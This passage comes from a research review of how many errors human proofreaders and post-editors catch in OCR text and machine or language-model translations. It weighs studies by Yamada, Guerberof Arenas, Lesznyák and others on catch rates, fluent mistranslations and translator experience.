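
The overlap also overstates the share of errors each reader caught. Each found 40 of the other's 55 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 73%. But counting the 17 that both missed, there were about 87 errors, and each reader caught only 63% of them. This implies a correlation between their misses (r) of about 0.25. With the same correlation, two readers who each caught 80% of errors would together miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The exact value of r means little because it comes from one book and an approximate count. Still, a second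 reader clearly helped a lot, even though the two missed some of the same errors.

The two people who checked the Alpine sample also each found only about three-quarters of the errors the other found, judging by their level of agreement. When both changed a word, they always made the same correction, so their differences probably came from overlooking errors rather than disagreeing about them. Both were careful readers who knew they were measuring quality, but they were looking for errors that the volunteers had already missed.

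Second readings take a lot of work on a large collection. Digitalkoot, a Finnish project that Clematide and colleagues describe, turned OCR correction into simple games. It accepted a word only when several players agreed, and it included words with known answers to detect cheating. The share of correct words rose from 85% to over 99%, but players completed only 8 million small tasks in 22 months, while the newspapers contained 837 million words.

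### Seeing someone else's transcription first

A second volunteer can transcribe a text from scratch or start from the first volunteer's transcription. In 2018, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, using handwritten letters from the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery collection. The earlier transcriptions that volunteers saw were made by other people, so the study did not test how well people correct machine output.

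The experiment ran on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. The site divided its logged-in users between two versions of the task, with about 1,600 in one and 1,500 in the other. In the independent version, each person transcribed lines without seeing anyone else's attempt. In the collaborative version, volunteers could open earlier transcriptions of a line and accept one, edit it or write their own. In both, software aligned the transcriptions word by word and took the most common word in each position. It treated a line as finished when an average of three people agreed on its words.

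An expert transcribed five randomly chosen letters, 19 pages in all, for comparison. The collaborative text was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the independent text was closer on 4, and they tied on 1. The collaborative group was also faster, producing about 245,000 lines to the independent group's 187,000. It finished its letters in October 2018, when the independent group was less than half done. Zooniverse then closed the independent version.

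The difference in quality is less certain than that decision suggests. The reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.04. Both tests treat the 19 pages as separate evidence, although pages of the same letter share handwriting and probably many volunteers. All visitors who hadn't logged in went to the independent version, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

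Some of the gap also had little to do with reading accuracy. The independent version did far worse on three pages. Two of them included small print, and the software merged neighbouring lines into nonsense. Many of the independent volunteers had also given up on the cramped handwriting near the bottom. Excluding the three pages made the average gap smaller but more consistent, and strengthened the statistical result. So the collaborative method probably produced better text, at least partly because seeing someone else's attempt helped people keep going with difficult lines.

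When volunteers opened an earlier transcription, they accepted it unchanged about 80% of the time. Blickhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the first transcriptions were good. They may have been, but volunteers could also have accepted errors because the existing text anchored them. Anchoring also weakens the rule that three people must agree, because two people can accept a word that the first misread, whereas three people working independently would all have to make the same mistake. If volunteers start from a machine's transcription, they could all begin with the same error.

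### Errors that read like correct text

Volunteers find many OCR errors because the text looks wrong, and better software could remove that clue. Clematide and colleagues tried a program that automatically replaced an unknown word with a similar known one. They limited it to words of more than 15 letters because nobody would be checking the replacements. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to guess a garbled word of any length. It will often be right, but its mistakes are likely to be real words that fit. It might replace an unfamiliar surname with a common one, or one plausible year with another. AI models that transcribe directly from the page image can make the same kind of mistake.

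Older software already made some errors that look like correct text. About 19% of the distinct misreadings that the Alpine volunteers corrected were words that occur elsewhere in the books. Sometimes the program had modernised the spelling, giving "complètement" where the page had the older French "complétement". A reader who knows modern French would see nothing wrong without looking at the image.

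Such errors also get past some of the shortcuts that projects use. Distributed Proofreaders has a mode that lets volunteers edit only words that the spellchecker doesn't know. The original reCAPTCHA, which had website visitors type in distorted words to prove they were human, showed them words that two OCR programs had read differently. A plausible wrong word passes the spellchecker, and if both programs make the same mistake, no visitor is shown the word.

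In an invented example, volunteers catch 90% of garbled words but only 50% of wrong words that look right. If a language model repairs most of the garbled words and adds a few plausible errors of its own, the volunteers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

| | Garbled words | Plausible wrong words | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OCR | 810 | 190 | 82% | 176 |
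| After a language model | 81 | 250 | 60% | 133 |

The overall catch rate falls even though the volunteers are no worse at catching either kind of error. They miss fewer errors in total, but the number of plausible errors they miss rises from 95 to 125, and those are the ones that can mislead a historian about a name or a date.

The real proportions could be quite different. The Alpine volunteers worked in 2014, the California figures are from 2013, and most of the Distributed Proofreaders analyses are from about 2008, so none of their catch rates apply to text that a modern language model has already cleaned up. A volunteer has to compare the text with the image to catch a plausible wrong word, even where the sentence makes sense. That takes longer than looking for garbled words, and on most lines the volunteer will find no error.

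## Student post-editors before and after neural machine translation

Machine translation errors went from garbled to plausible about ten years ago, when neural systems replaced statistical ones. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) compared two experiments that measured how well Japanese students corrected each kind of error. The experiments tested different students, each group once, so they show the effect of a new machine and not of years of practice.

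A statistical system, the kind Google used until 2016, learns from a large collection of existing translations how people usually translate short phrases. It splits a new sentence into phrases and looks for the combination of translations that best fits the source and reads most naturally. But it checks how naturally the text reads only a few words at a time, so longer sentences often have jumbled word order, wrong particles or untranslated words. A neural system converts the whole sentence into numbers and writes the translation word by word, based on the source and everything it has written so far. The result usually reads as if a person had written it. When the system mistranslates, it still tends to produce a fluent sentence, but with a different meaning. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in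 which neural systems sacrificed accuracy completely for fluency when translating unfamiliar subjects.

### The same text with two engines

Two groups of students, working at home, corrected machine translations of the same 486-word passage about Steve Jobs from the English Wikipedia. The first group, 43 students from two universities, corrected the output of Google's statistical engine for a study published in 2014. The second group, 28 students at Kansai University, corrected the output of the neural engine from June 2017. Both groups scored about 800 on the TOEIC, an English test with a maximum of 990. They were taking a practical translation course that spent two or three classes on post-editing, but translation was not their main subject.

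Yamada marked the errors in the raw translations and counted how many of the major ones each student corrected.

| | Statistical engine | Neural engine |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the raw translation | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the raw translation | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, per student | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors escaped, per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate, major errors | 77.7% | 68% |
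| Lowest and highest catch rate | 41%, 93% | 40%, 90% |
| Perceived effort (translating from scratch = 100) | 75.1 | 79.1 |
| Amount of text changed (0 to 1) | 0.247 | 0.210 |

The second group changed significantly less text, but the difference in perceived effort was not significant. Yamada infers that the neural engine's errors took more effort per edit.

### How far the catch rate could have fallen

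The final translations were much better even though the second group caught a smaller share of the major errors. If that group had matched the first group's 77.7%, 2.2 major errors would have escaped per student instead of 3.2. So the lower catch rate added about one error per student, while the better engine prevented nearly five.

To find the break-even point, we can ask what catch rate (c) would have let as many errors escape as in 2014:

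10 × (1 − c) = 6.9, so c = 31%

The catch rate could have fallen to 31%, less than half its old level, without students missing more major errors than they did with the statistical engine. The weakest student in the second group caught 40% and left six major errors, fewer than the average student in the first group.

More text could also cancel the gain. Since 6.9 ÷ 3.2 is about 2.2, a student who corrected some 1,050 words of neural output would leave as many major errors as one who corrected 486 words of statistical output. The students didn't find neural output any easier to correct, so the extra text is less likely to come from time they saved than from customers who start using machine translation for texts they would once have given to a translator or left untranslated.

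These calculations count all major errors as equally harmful. Readers can tell that a garbled sentence is wrong and check the original, but a fluent mistranslation gives them no reason to check. If the errors that post-editors missed in the neural engine's output did 2.2 times as much harm on average as those they missed in the older engine's, the gain would disappear. A ratio that high is conceivable for a contract or a medical leaflet, but we can't test it with Yamada's data.

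### The mistranslations that students missed

Yamada divided the text into 26 segments, most of them single sentences. Two of these segments contained more than half of the errors left after the second group finished.

The worst result, 38%, was for a sentence about Apple in 1996. The company had failed to deliver a new operating system, and Gil Amelio "turned to NeXT Computer". The neural engine translated this as Amelio moving to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese read naturally, and most students left it unchanged. A student who knew that Amelio was running Apple at the time would have had good reason to check the translation.

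In the other sentence, with 14%, Jobs "was credited in *Toy Story* (1995) as an executive producer". In the engine's translation, he had joined *Toy Story* as a member. The students made more changes than average here but often failed to fix the problem. Some wrote that he had invested money, which is a reasonable guess about Jobs but isn't in the original sentence.

These two sentences had also been the worst in the first experiment. Two others that had caused many errors in that experiment no longer did. The new engine seems to have stopped making many of the errors that students could catch, while still making some of those they couldn't. That alone could explain the lower catch rate. Suppose three of the ten major errors were in the two difficult sentences, and Yamada's percentages refer to major errors. The students would then have caught about 45% of those three errors and 78% of the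 other seven. The first group's overall rate was also 78%.

Yamada's explanation is that the neural engine makes the same kinds of mistake as the students. When the students translated from scratch, 42% of their errors distorted the meaning, by far the largest category. The neural engine made a similar mix of errors, but with more wrong terminology. The statistical engine made many more errors of other kinds, such as untranslated words, overly literal phrases and wrong particles. A native speaker of Japanese can spot a wrong particle without looking at the English, but needs better English than the machine's to spot a distorted meaning. Yamada cites a Japanese developer's claim that neural engines could already score 900 on the TOEIC.

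A student who would have mistranslated the same phrase is a poor check on the machine, just as a second proofreader adds little if they miss the same errors as the first. But a similar mix of error types doesn't prove that students and the machine mistranslate the same phrases. To test that, one group could translate the Steve Jobs text from scratch while another corrects the machine's version. If the first group often misread "turned to" as well, Yamada's explanation would look much stronger.

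It also matters whether the student noticed a difficulty. In a separate study, Yamada and colleagues interviewed students about mistranslations. In some cases the students had noticed nothing, either through carelessness or because they had learned the wrong meaning of a word. In others they had noticed the problem but found no solution, guessed wrong, or understood the source and still chose bad wording. More careful checking would help with carelessness, but it wouldn't do much for a student who is sure that "turned to" means "moved to".

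### One text and ten errors

The fall in the catch rate is weak evidence by itself. With only ten major errors, a single error that nobody catches lowers the rate by 10 points, about the whole difference between the groups. In the paper's abstract, Yamada describes the second group's error correction as poorer, but reports no significant difference in the conclusion. The drop in the number of uncaught errors is more convincing, because the neural engine made only a third as many major errors on the same text.

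The groups used different translation engines, but they also came from different universities and worked about three years apart. The students had a week to finish, and nobody controlled how long they spent or what help they used. The text was short and about a famous person, so they may have known more about its subject than they would for most texts.

None of the students were professionals. Yamada compares their catch rates with a professional standard of 85%. That figure comes from a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes, in which one set of post-editors corrected 85% of the errors in English business texts translated into Italian, and it would be different for other texts. Many of the errors those post-editors missed concerned accuracy, while fluency errors declined.

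Zouhar and colleagues compared engines in a better-controlled way. They gave 15 professional post-editors 99 passages of English with Czech translations from 13 neural engines, ten of which were versions of one system at different stages of training. Each post-editor received a mix of documents from different engines. Another 17 professionals then reviewed the results. Better engines led to fewer changes, but an engine's score did not reliably predict the quality of the final text.

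If the final texts really were equally good, the post-editors who received worse translations must have corrected more errors, and probably a larger share of them. The catch rate would then fall as engines improve, but without the gain in final quality that Yamada found. However, most of the engines were close in quality, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The post-editors also changed some of the wording when the "machine" output was a finished human translation, which suggests that part of their work was a matter of taste.

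Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, also found that the best engine doesn't always lead to the best final text. They compared three neural engines on French translations of research abstracts about language technology. DeepL produced the best raw translations, but the edited versions of Systran's output scored higher (89.7 out of 100, against 84.5 for DeepL's). They examined only 24 machine translations in detail, so this result could be due to chance.

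Their comparison of reviewers is more useful for understanding fluent mistranslation. Four translators, linguists and translation students corrected 194 of 358 machine errors (54%), while 16 researchers in the field corrected 255 of 353 (72%). Minder and colleagues had encouraged the researchers to edit their own papers, so many of them knew what the text was supposed to say. This fits the Amelio example, where a reader who knew the subject would have noticed an error that was hard to see in good Japanese. The researchers also changed correct text more often, 132 times compared with 75, and 33 of those changes introduced an error.

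### Translations by language models

*Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) is the closest match to Yamada's experiments that uses a large language model. Twenty students in Spain each had ChatGPT-4.5 translate a 127-word German news item about inflation into Spanish, then corrected the result in a 45-minute class. They corrected 37 of 67 recorded ChatGPT errors (55%), left 23 untouched and replaced 7 with a different error.

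The students corrected all 12 errors of style and formatting. They corrected only 10 of 20 errors in terminology, 2 of 5 in meaning and 3 of 14 in verb tense. In one typical case, ChatGPT wrote that experts "expected" a larger rise in prices where the German says that they "had expected" one. Both are good Spanish, and only a comparison with the German shows the difference. (Some translators might not call it an error at all, which is a problem for anyone who has to count errors in fluent text.)

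Students also introduced 28 errors by changing correct wording. The edited versions therefore contained 58 errors, only nine fewer than the 67 ChatGPT had made.

The 55% is very uncertain. All the recorded errors come from 12 of the students, and the other eight have no recorded corrections, errors or unneeded edits. Mihalache and Varela Salinas treat those eight students' work as free of errors but acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students were confident in the text or made little effort. Assuming the eight started with as many errors each as the others, the catch rate for the whole class would be about 73% if they corrected them all and about 33% if they accepted ChatGPT's text unchanged. The text was also so short that students were mostly dealing with the same five or six errors.

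Shao et al. had 30 master's students in China post-edit DeepL, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 translations between Chinese and English. The final texts contained fewer errors when the students started from a language model's output than from DeepL's, while their overall workload didn't differ significantly. Yamada similarly found a better final text for about the same effort. We can't infer the catch rate from this result, because the language models may have made fewer errors in the first place.

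Professionals miss serious errors in such text too. In *Smarter edits* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced Dutch translators working without highlighting to help them fixed 62.5% of the critical errors planted in a language model's translations.

| Study | Reviewers | Machine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada, first group | 43 students | Statistical | 77.7% |
| Yamada, second group | 28 students | Neural | 68% |
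| Minder and colleagues | 4 translators, linguists and students | Three neural engines | 54% |
| Minder and colleagues | 16 subject experts | Three neural engines | 72% |
| Mihalache and Varela Salinas | 12 students with recorded errors | Language model | 55% |
| van Tellingen and colleagues | 8 professionals | Language model | 62.5% (planted errors) |

Only the first two rows of this table use the same text. The others differ in language, difficulty and what counts as an error, so the table doesn't establish a decline in catch rates from statistical engines to language models. The evidence is better on which errors people miss. With both neural engines and language models, students caught more of the errors that looked wrong in their own language than of those they could find only by checking the source. We don't know whether catch rates have fallen further since 2017. A good way to find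 out would be to run Yamada's text through a current language model and give the result to a third group of students. However, today's best models are well ahead of those in these studies and might make too few errors in 486 words to measure a catch rate.

### Knowing the machine's common errors

The international standard ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for full post-editing and for the people who do it. According to Yamada, post-editors must have "a basic understanding of common errors that an MT system makes". But Yamada points out that different engines make different errors and that nobody can predict how they will change.

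Someone who learned post-editing on the statistical engine would have looked for untranslated words and wrong particles, which were no longer the main problem in 2017. Someone who learned on an early neural engine might now focus too much on words with several meanings. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that ten leading systems handled 97% of ambiguous words correctly but only 80% of idioms and other fixed expressions. The systems' remaining errors, such as word order copied from English, resembled those of beginner translators.

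Some of the systems' behaviour was new that year. Of the 42 systems entered, 33 wrote Russian verbs with both masculine and feminine endings where the English didn't specify the person's sex, which earlier systems hadn't done consistently. Some also corrected mistakes in the source text without flagging them. This may be welcome in a news article, but a translator working on a contract would normally have to point out the mistake.

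The post-editing standard has changed more slowly than machine translation. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, says the project dates from 2012, a 2022 review left the text unchanged, and work on a new version began in October 2023. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a draft on 11 September 2026 and took comments until 11 November. The draft's title uses "non-human translation output" instead of "machine translation", and DIN lists sections on generative AI, language models and continuing training for post-editors.

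Knowing what errors one engine makes may not help with another, even one in use at the same time. In the study by Minder and colleagues, about a quarter of the errors made by DeepL and eTranslation changed the content, compared with about a tenth of Systran's, and only eTranslation invented material. The post-editors could not use knowledge of a particular engine's errors, because nobody had told them which engine had produced the text.

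## Whether translators catch more errors with experience

Yamada's students had spent two or three classes on post-editing. A professional who has done it for years has seen thousands of machine errors, which could make them better or worse at catching new ones. Practice may teach a translator where an engine tends to go wrong, but long exposure may also make wrong phrasing look normal, an effect this report calls "habituation". Both could happen to the same translator, who might learn to spot wrong terms while growing used to clumsy word order.

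Comparing post-editing with unaided translation helps to tell these effects apart, because a weak translator leaves errors in both. If habituation is real, experienced translators should do worse than newcomers on machine output but at least as well when they translate from scratch. If practice with machine errors helps, people who have post-edited a lot should have an advantage on machine output that they don't have when translating from scratch.

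Most of the evidence comes from comparing translators with different amounts of experience at a single point in time. Two studies followed the same people over time, one tracking five professionals for six weeks and the other tracking 23 students for about 20 months, but neither reports what share of errors they caught.

### A pilot with eight translators

The idea of habituation comes from a small 2008 pilot, which Guerberof Arenas described in *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories*. Eight professional translators translated 791 English words about supply-chain software into Spanish. For a third of the text, they saw suggestions from a statistical translation engine. For another third, they saw past human translations of similar but not identical sentences, drawn from a database called a translation memory. They translated the rest from scratch.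 The translators didn't know where a suggestion came from and couldn't return to a sentence after moving on.

| Errors left per translator | Four more experienced | Four less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Translation memory | 8.0 | 8.25 |
| From scratch | 3.25 | 3.5 |

The experienced group did slightly better when translating from scratch but worse on machine output, as we would expect from habituation. Guerberof Arenas suggested that familiarity with machine translation might stop people from noticing even very visible errors, but added that the small number of translators could also explain the result.

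The small number of translators is the better explanation for the gap. One experienced translator left 9 errors in the machine-translated part, while the other experienced translators averaged 3.7. Randomly dividing the same eight people into two groups of four would produce a gap at least this large about 63% of the time.

The types of error don't fit the explanation well either. The raw machine translation had 27 errors, and 25 of them were language errors, such as wrong word order or verbs that didn't agree with their subjects. The eight edited versions together had 8 language errors left in this part. Even if the four experienced translators had left all 8, they would have corrected 92% of the engine's language errors, so they were still seeing most of them. Most of the remaining errors concerned accuracy or terminology. The count for the raw text includes no accuracy errors, so either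 the translators introduced them or the count missed them. Because of this uncertainty, the pilot can't give an overall catch rate.

The results for the translation memory may be more relevant to today's machines. Its suggestions needed 22 corrections and the engine's output needed 27, yet the translators left 65 errors in the memory's suggestions and only 34 in the engine's output. Guerberof Arenas thinks they checked the English less often because the memory's suggestions read naturally. Experience made almost no difference here. Neural engines and language models also produce text that reads naturally, so experience may not help translators much in catching their errors.

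### The larger study of 24 translators

For Guerberof Arenas's 2012 thesis, 24 professionals did a similar job on a longer text (2,124 words), again from English into Spanish and with a statistical engine. Three professional reviewers counted the errors. The translators answered a questionnaire about their years in the business, knowledge of the subject and tools, post-editing and typing speed, and were sorted into four groups by a statistical procedure. Guerberof Arenas reports the results by group in *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-editing*.

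| Group | People | Machine translation (757 words) | Translation memory (618 words) | From scratch (749 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most experienced, over 8 years | 8 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Experienced, mostly 6 to 8 years | 8 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| Experienced, but with little or no post-editing | 6 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| Novices | 2 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 24.7 |

(The figures are estimated errors left per translator.) The most experienced group left the fewest errors in machine output, the opposite of what the pilot suggested.

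For machine translation, the 95% confidence interval for the novices is 7.7 to 15.9 errors, which doesn't overlap with the most experienced translators' interval of 4.8 to 7.3. The difference between these two groups is therefore probably larger than chance would produce among these 24 people. Guerberof Arenas considers the novices' result not significantly different from the others' because the intervals overlap, but this is true only for the two middle groups. There were only two novices, so their results can't tell us much about novices in general.

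Those two were also the fastest, processing about 30 words of machine output a minute, compared with about 20 for the most experienced group. Most of their errors in the other two parts of the text were wrong terms that they could have corrected by checking the glossary. Guerberof Arenas concludes that they skipped the glossary to save time. If so, they lacked the habit of looking things up more than the ability to notice a wrong term, and an employer could probably teach that habit much faster than eight years of practice would.

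The novices made 2.4 times as many errors as the most experienced group when translating from scratch, and left 1.9 times as many in machine output. A general difference in translating ability and care could account for both gaps. There is no sign that the experienced translators had a special skill for catching machine errors, and the gap was smaller with machine output.

The third group, six experienced translators who had done little or no post-editing, is more informative about practice with machine errors. They left the fewest errors of any group in the translation-memory part, but 26% more errors per word in machine output than in memory output. The eight most experienced translators, all of whom post-edited, left 24% fewer errors per word in machine output than in memory output. This is what we'd expect if post-editing teaches people something specific about machine errors. But both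 groups are small, and the three experienced groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

The study is a poor test of habituation, since few of the translators had worked much with machine translation. Nineteen of the 24 had been post-editing for less than four years or had never done it. For 22 of the 24, post-editing had made up no more than a quarter of their work over the previous three years. Translators who spend most of every working day correcting machine output, as some now do, might respond differently.

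### Who decides what counts as an error

Guerberof Arenas, in *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, reports statistically significant differences between the three reviewers who counted the errors. In the novices' machine-translated segments, one reviewer found an average of 8 errors and another found 13. By the more lenient reviewer's count, the novices had slightly fewer errors than the second most experienced group (8.0 against 8.75). Relying on a single reviewer could therefore have led to a different conclusion about experience.

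The reviewers were also senior translators. Guerberof Arenas asks whether younger translators have a different idea of quality, in which case the reviewers may have marked phrasing that a novice had considered and found acceptable. Habituation could also change a translator's standards, so that someone who has read machine output for years still notices an odd phrase but no longer thinks it worth changing. An error count doesn't show whether a translator overlooked a phrase or chose to leave it, and clearer instructions would help only if the translator chose to leave it.

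Two small studies from 2010, both cited by Guerberof Arenas, suggest that professionals are more willing than trainees to change text. Depraetere found that ten translation trainees followed the instruction not to rephrase sentences whose meaning was clear, but were not critical enough and left errors they should have corrected. De Almeida and O'Brien found that the most experienced of six professionals worked fastest and made fewer mistakes, but also made the most changes that were only a matter of preference. Experienced post-editors may just need less evidence of an error before they change something (a lower criterion, in signal detection theory). That would raise their catch rate even if they were no better at telling errors from acceptable text.

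### Why a comparison of groups can mislead

Veteran translators can catch more errors than novices even if nobody improves with experience, because weaker translators may be more likely to leave the trade. Imagine 100 new translators, half of whom catch 60% of errors and half 80%, for an average of 70%. Ten years later, 10 of the weaker half and 40 of the stronger half are still translating. If their abilities haven't changed, they catch 76% on average. A researcher who compared them with a similar group of beginners would find a six-point difference and could wrongly attribute it to experience.

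The same effect can hide a decline. If habituation had lowered each of the 50 veterans' scores by five points, they would average 71%, still slightly above the newcomers' 70%. It would look as if experience doesn't matter much, even though every veteran had become worse.

Translators who started at different times also learned different things. The two novices in the study of 24 had been post-editing throughout their careers, while older colleagues had first spent years translating without a machine. If the veterans do better today, those early years may be the reason. The next generation wouldn't have that experience and might never reach the same level, however long they worked.

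Experience also includes knowledge of the subject. In the study by Minder and colleagues, subject experts caught more machine errors than a group of translators, linguists and students. That group was too mixed to show whether longer practice as a translator would have reduced the difference.

### Five professionals over six weeks

In *Learning Advanced Post-editing*, Alabau, Carl and colleagues (2016) followed five professional translators from an agency in Madrid during May and June 2014. The translators post-edited Spanish machine translations of 24 English news texts, each about 1,000 words long, at a rate of four a week. They did half of the texts in the ordinary way and half with an interactive tool, which proposed a new ending for the sentence after almost every keystroke.

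The translators gradually spent less time typing with the interactive tool. With ordinary post-editing they showed no improvement over the six weeks, although one of them had never done it professionally. Over the whole period the interactive tool was still slightly slower, at 530 milliseconds per character of the English text against 506. Using only the four weeks in which the translators worked from home, Alabau and colleagues projected that the interactive tool would become faster than ordinary post-editing between the sixth and seventh week. In the sixth week, when the translators worked at the agency with an eye-tracker and had a difficult legal text, their typing time went up again.

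The study was about speed, and its results don't include how many errors the translators missed. All five were fast typists who kept typing over suggestions that were already right. To benefit from the tool, they had to learn to slow down and accept more of its suggestions. That saves keystrokes when the suggestions are good, but it could also let plausible wrong ones through. Translators could therefore get faster with practice while catching a larger, smaller or unchanged share of errors.

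The least experienced translators may be the most likely to rely on such a tool. In the questionnaire at the end, four of the five participants said they would rather work without the interactive suggestions. The exception, who had one year of experience and no formal training in translation, said the tool helped with finding equivalents. One person is not much evidence, but the least experienced indexers at the National Library of Medicine also used suggestions more.

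Each translator post-edited only about 12,000 words in the ordinary way during the study. Four of them already had post-editing experience, so they may have done most of their learning before the study began. Six weeks is also a very short time for habituation to appear in people who already read machine output at work.

### Students followed through a master's degree

The longest study that followed the same people is *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026). It tested master's students in Hungary in September of their first year, in 2020 or 2021, and gave them the same tasks again about 20 months later, at the end of their degree. Some translated a 127-word English abstract about bilingualism from scratch, while others corrected DeepL's translation of it until they thought it good enough to publish. Two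 raters marked the errors in the finished texts.

Some students dropped out or didn't follow the instructions, which left 13 who post-edited both times and 10 who translated both times. The table shows Lesznyák's average number of errors per student.

| Type of error | Post-editing, first year | Post-editing, second year | Translating, first year | Translating, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
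| Accuracy | 7.19 | 6.46 | 10.65 | 8.30 |
| Fluency (grammar and spelling) | 4.31 | 2.69 | 5.55 | 5.10 |
| Style | 5.96 | 5.58 | 5.80 | 5.85 |
| Terminology | 3.65 | 4.38 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Total | 21.12 | 19.12 | 25.40 | 23.15 |

The post-editors left two fewer errors after their translation training, a statistically significant change. They had received no specific training in post-editing, and Lesznyák takes the result as a sign that ordinary translation training helps people correct machine output.

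The translators improved by 2.25 errors on average and the post-editors by 2.00, so the averages don't support Lesznyák's further claim that the post-editors' improvement was more pronounced. A direct test found no significant difference between these changes. The translators' improvement fell short of statistical significance only because their results varied more. With so few students, the data are also compatible with either group improving by about four errors more than the other. The most natural reading is that both groups became somewhat better at translation in general, but a gain or loss specific to catching machine errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

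These are counts of the errors left, including any the students introduced. If the students corrected the same DeepL text both times, as the description implies, a lower count means that they caught more of its errors, added fewer of their own, or both.

Nearly all of the clear improvement was in fluency errors, which look wrong in the students' own language. These fell by 38%. Accuracy errors, which a student can usually find only by comparing the translation with the English, fell by 10%, and that change could easily be chance. Yamada's comparison of two engines suggests that a better machine makes fewer fluency errors, so a larger share of its mistakes are in meaning. If other students improve in the same way, training would help least with accuracy errors, which matter most in modern output.

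Students who post-edited and students who translated from scratch both made more terminology errors the second time, and the rise among post-editors was statistically significant. Two years of seeing the machine's terms could have made post-editors accept them more readily, but this would not explain the rise among the other students, who had been told not to use machine translation. Lesznyák mentions poor dictionaries and websites as a possible cause, and adds that nobody may have warned the post-editors about the weaknesses of machine translation with terms. The increase may also not be real, because the two raters agreed poorly about terminology and may have been inconsistent in applying the rule that each wrong term counts once, however often it appears.

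Starting from DeepL's output reduced errors more than training did. Among all first-year students, including those who later dropped out, Lesznyák counted an average of 22.2 errors for post-editors and 27.1 for translators. In the second year the averages were 18.8 and 22.8. Post-editors therefore made four or five fewer errors than translators, a difference about twice as large as the improvement from 20 months of study. First-year post-editors produced texts about as good as those of second-year translators. These figures describe the finished text and not the student's ability to judge it, so they don't show that unaided skill is no longer worth the cost of training. Lesznyák also found that some students couldn't decide whether the machine's output was acceptable, and that these students did worse. More practice in translating from scratch might help them, since producing a translation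 is one way to learn what a good one looks like.

The students who post-edited in both rounds took no test without the machine, so we can't tell whether their unaided skill grew, stayed the same or declined. Lesznyák names the lack of a third round of tests as a major limitation. Two rounds can't show whether people improve quickly and then level off, or improve and later get worse. We would expect the second pattern if practice helps first and habituation sets in afterwards.

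### What a translation company's records contain

Translation companies have far more data than any of these studies. For a doctorate at the University of Manchester, Terribile analysed records from the translation company TranslateMedia covering 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs over two and a half years. Terribile studied how fast people translated from scratch, post-edited neural machine translation and revised each other's work.

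Post-editing was usually faster than translating, but speeds varied so much that the averages can be misleading. The amount of text a post-editor changed also didn't correlate strongly with how long the work took. A post-editor may spend several minutes checking a sentence and then leave it unchanged, or change six words in a few seconds.

The records don't count missed errors. The closest measure is how much a second linguist, the reviser, changes the post-editor's text. If revisers changed less of a post-editor's work over the years, that might mean the post-editor was improving. But it could also mean that the engine had become better, that the reviser had come to trust a familiar colleague, or that both had grown used to the same machine phrasing. In the last case, the company would mistake the drop in revisions for an improvement.

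The data set is large but contains fairly little work from each person. Its ninety million words average about 102,000 for each of the 879 linguists. At 2,500 words a day, a common rate for translating without a machine, that is about 40 working days spread over two and a half years. Some linguists probably did much more than the average, and they would be the ones to study.

A researcher with access to such records could learn a good deal by comparing linguists who post-edited a great deal between two dates with others who post-edited very little. The researcher would sample each person's work from both dates and pay experts to count the errors in the raw machine output and in the post-edited text, without telling them who did the work or when. The engine would have improved for everyone, so a difference in how the two groups' catch rates changed would suggest an effect of practice. The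 comparison would be imperfect because a company gives more work to people it already considers good, and pay and workload may have changed more for some than for others. But it would at least measure the errors that people missed.

### No long-term study of professionals

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the same professional translators' catch rate over several years, or their unaided skill before and after years of post-editing. This is surprising, given how long the trade has used machine translation and how detailed its logs are. The company records cover two and a half years but don't include error counts. Lesznyák's study follows students rather than professionals, and counts only the errors left after correction. Habituation among professionals is therefore still a reasonable guess, suggested by one small pilot but not properly tested. The idea that practice with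 machine errors improves detection has slightly better support, but all of it comes from comparing different people.

The 24 translators in the study for Guerberof Arenas's thesis would be good people to test again. We know how many errors each left in machine output and how many they made without it, at a time when most had done little post-editing. Some have probably now been post-editing for a living for ten years or more, while others have continued mainly to translate. If the original files still exist, both groups could repeat the same tasks, and they probably wouldn't remember much of a software manual from before 2012. If the regular post-editors did worse than before when translating unaided, that would suggest deskilling. If they did worse only on the machine-translated part, that would be the first good evidence of habituation. The old engine's errors are no longer typical, so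 the translators would also need to correct output from a current system, though there would be no earlier results to compare with those.

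## Errors planted in translations given to professionals

The studies of experience relied on experts to find the errors, which is unnecessary when researchers plant the errors themselves. If a researcher hides 13 known errors in a text and the translator corrects 6 of them, the catch rate for those errors is 46%, and nobody has to search the rest of the text. Evans and colleagues did much the same in their mammogram experiment when they added known cancers to a clinic's caseload.

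The best translation experiment of this kind gave several groups the same text at the same time and varied only the help they got. It therefore shows the effect of that help rather than of practice or a new machine.

### What planted errors need

Experts who mark the errors in a text miss many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in machine-translated news and then review their own marks. In the review, the translators deleted 10% or 11% of their marks and added new ones, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese into English and 41% for English into German. If the new marks were real errors, the first pass had found at most about 75% and 69% of the errors, respectively. A catch rate based on one expert's list could be wrong by a similar amount.

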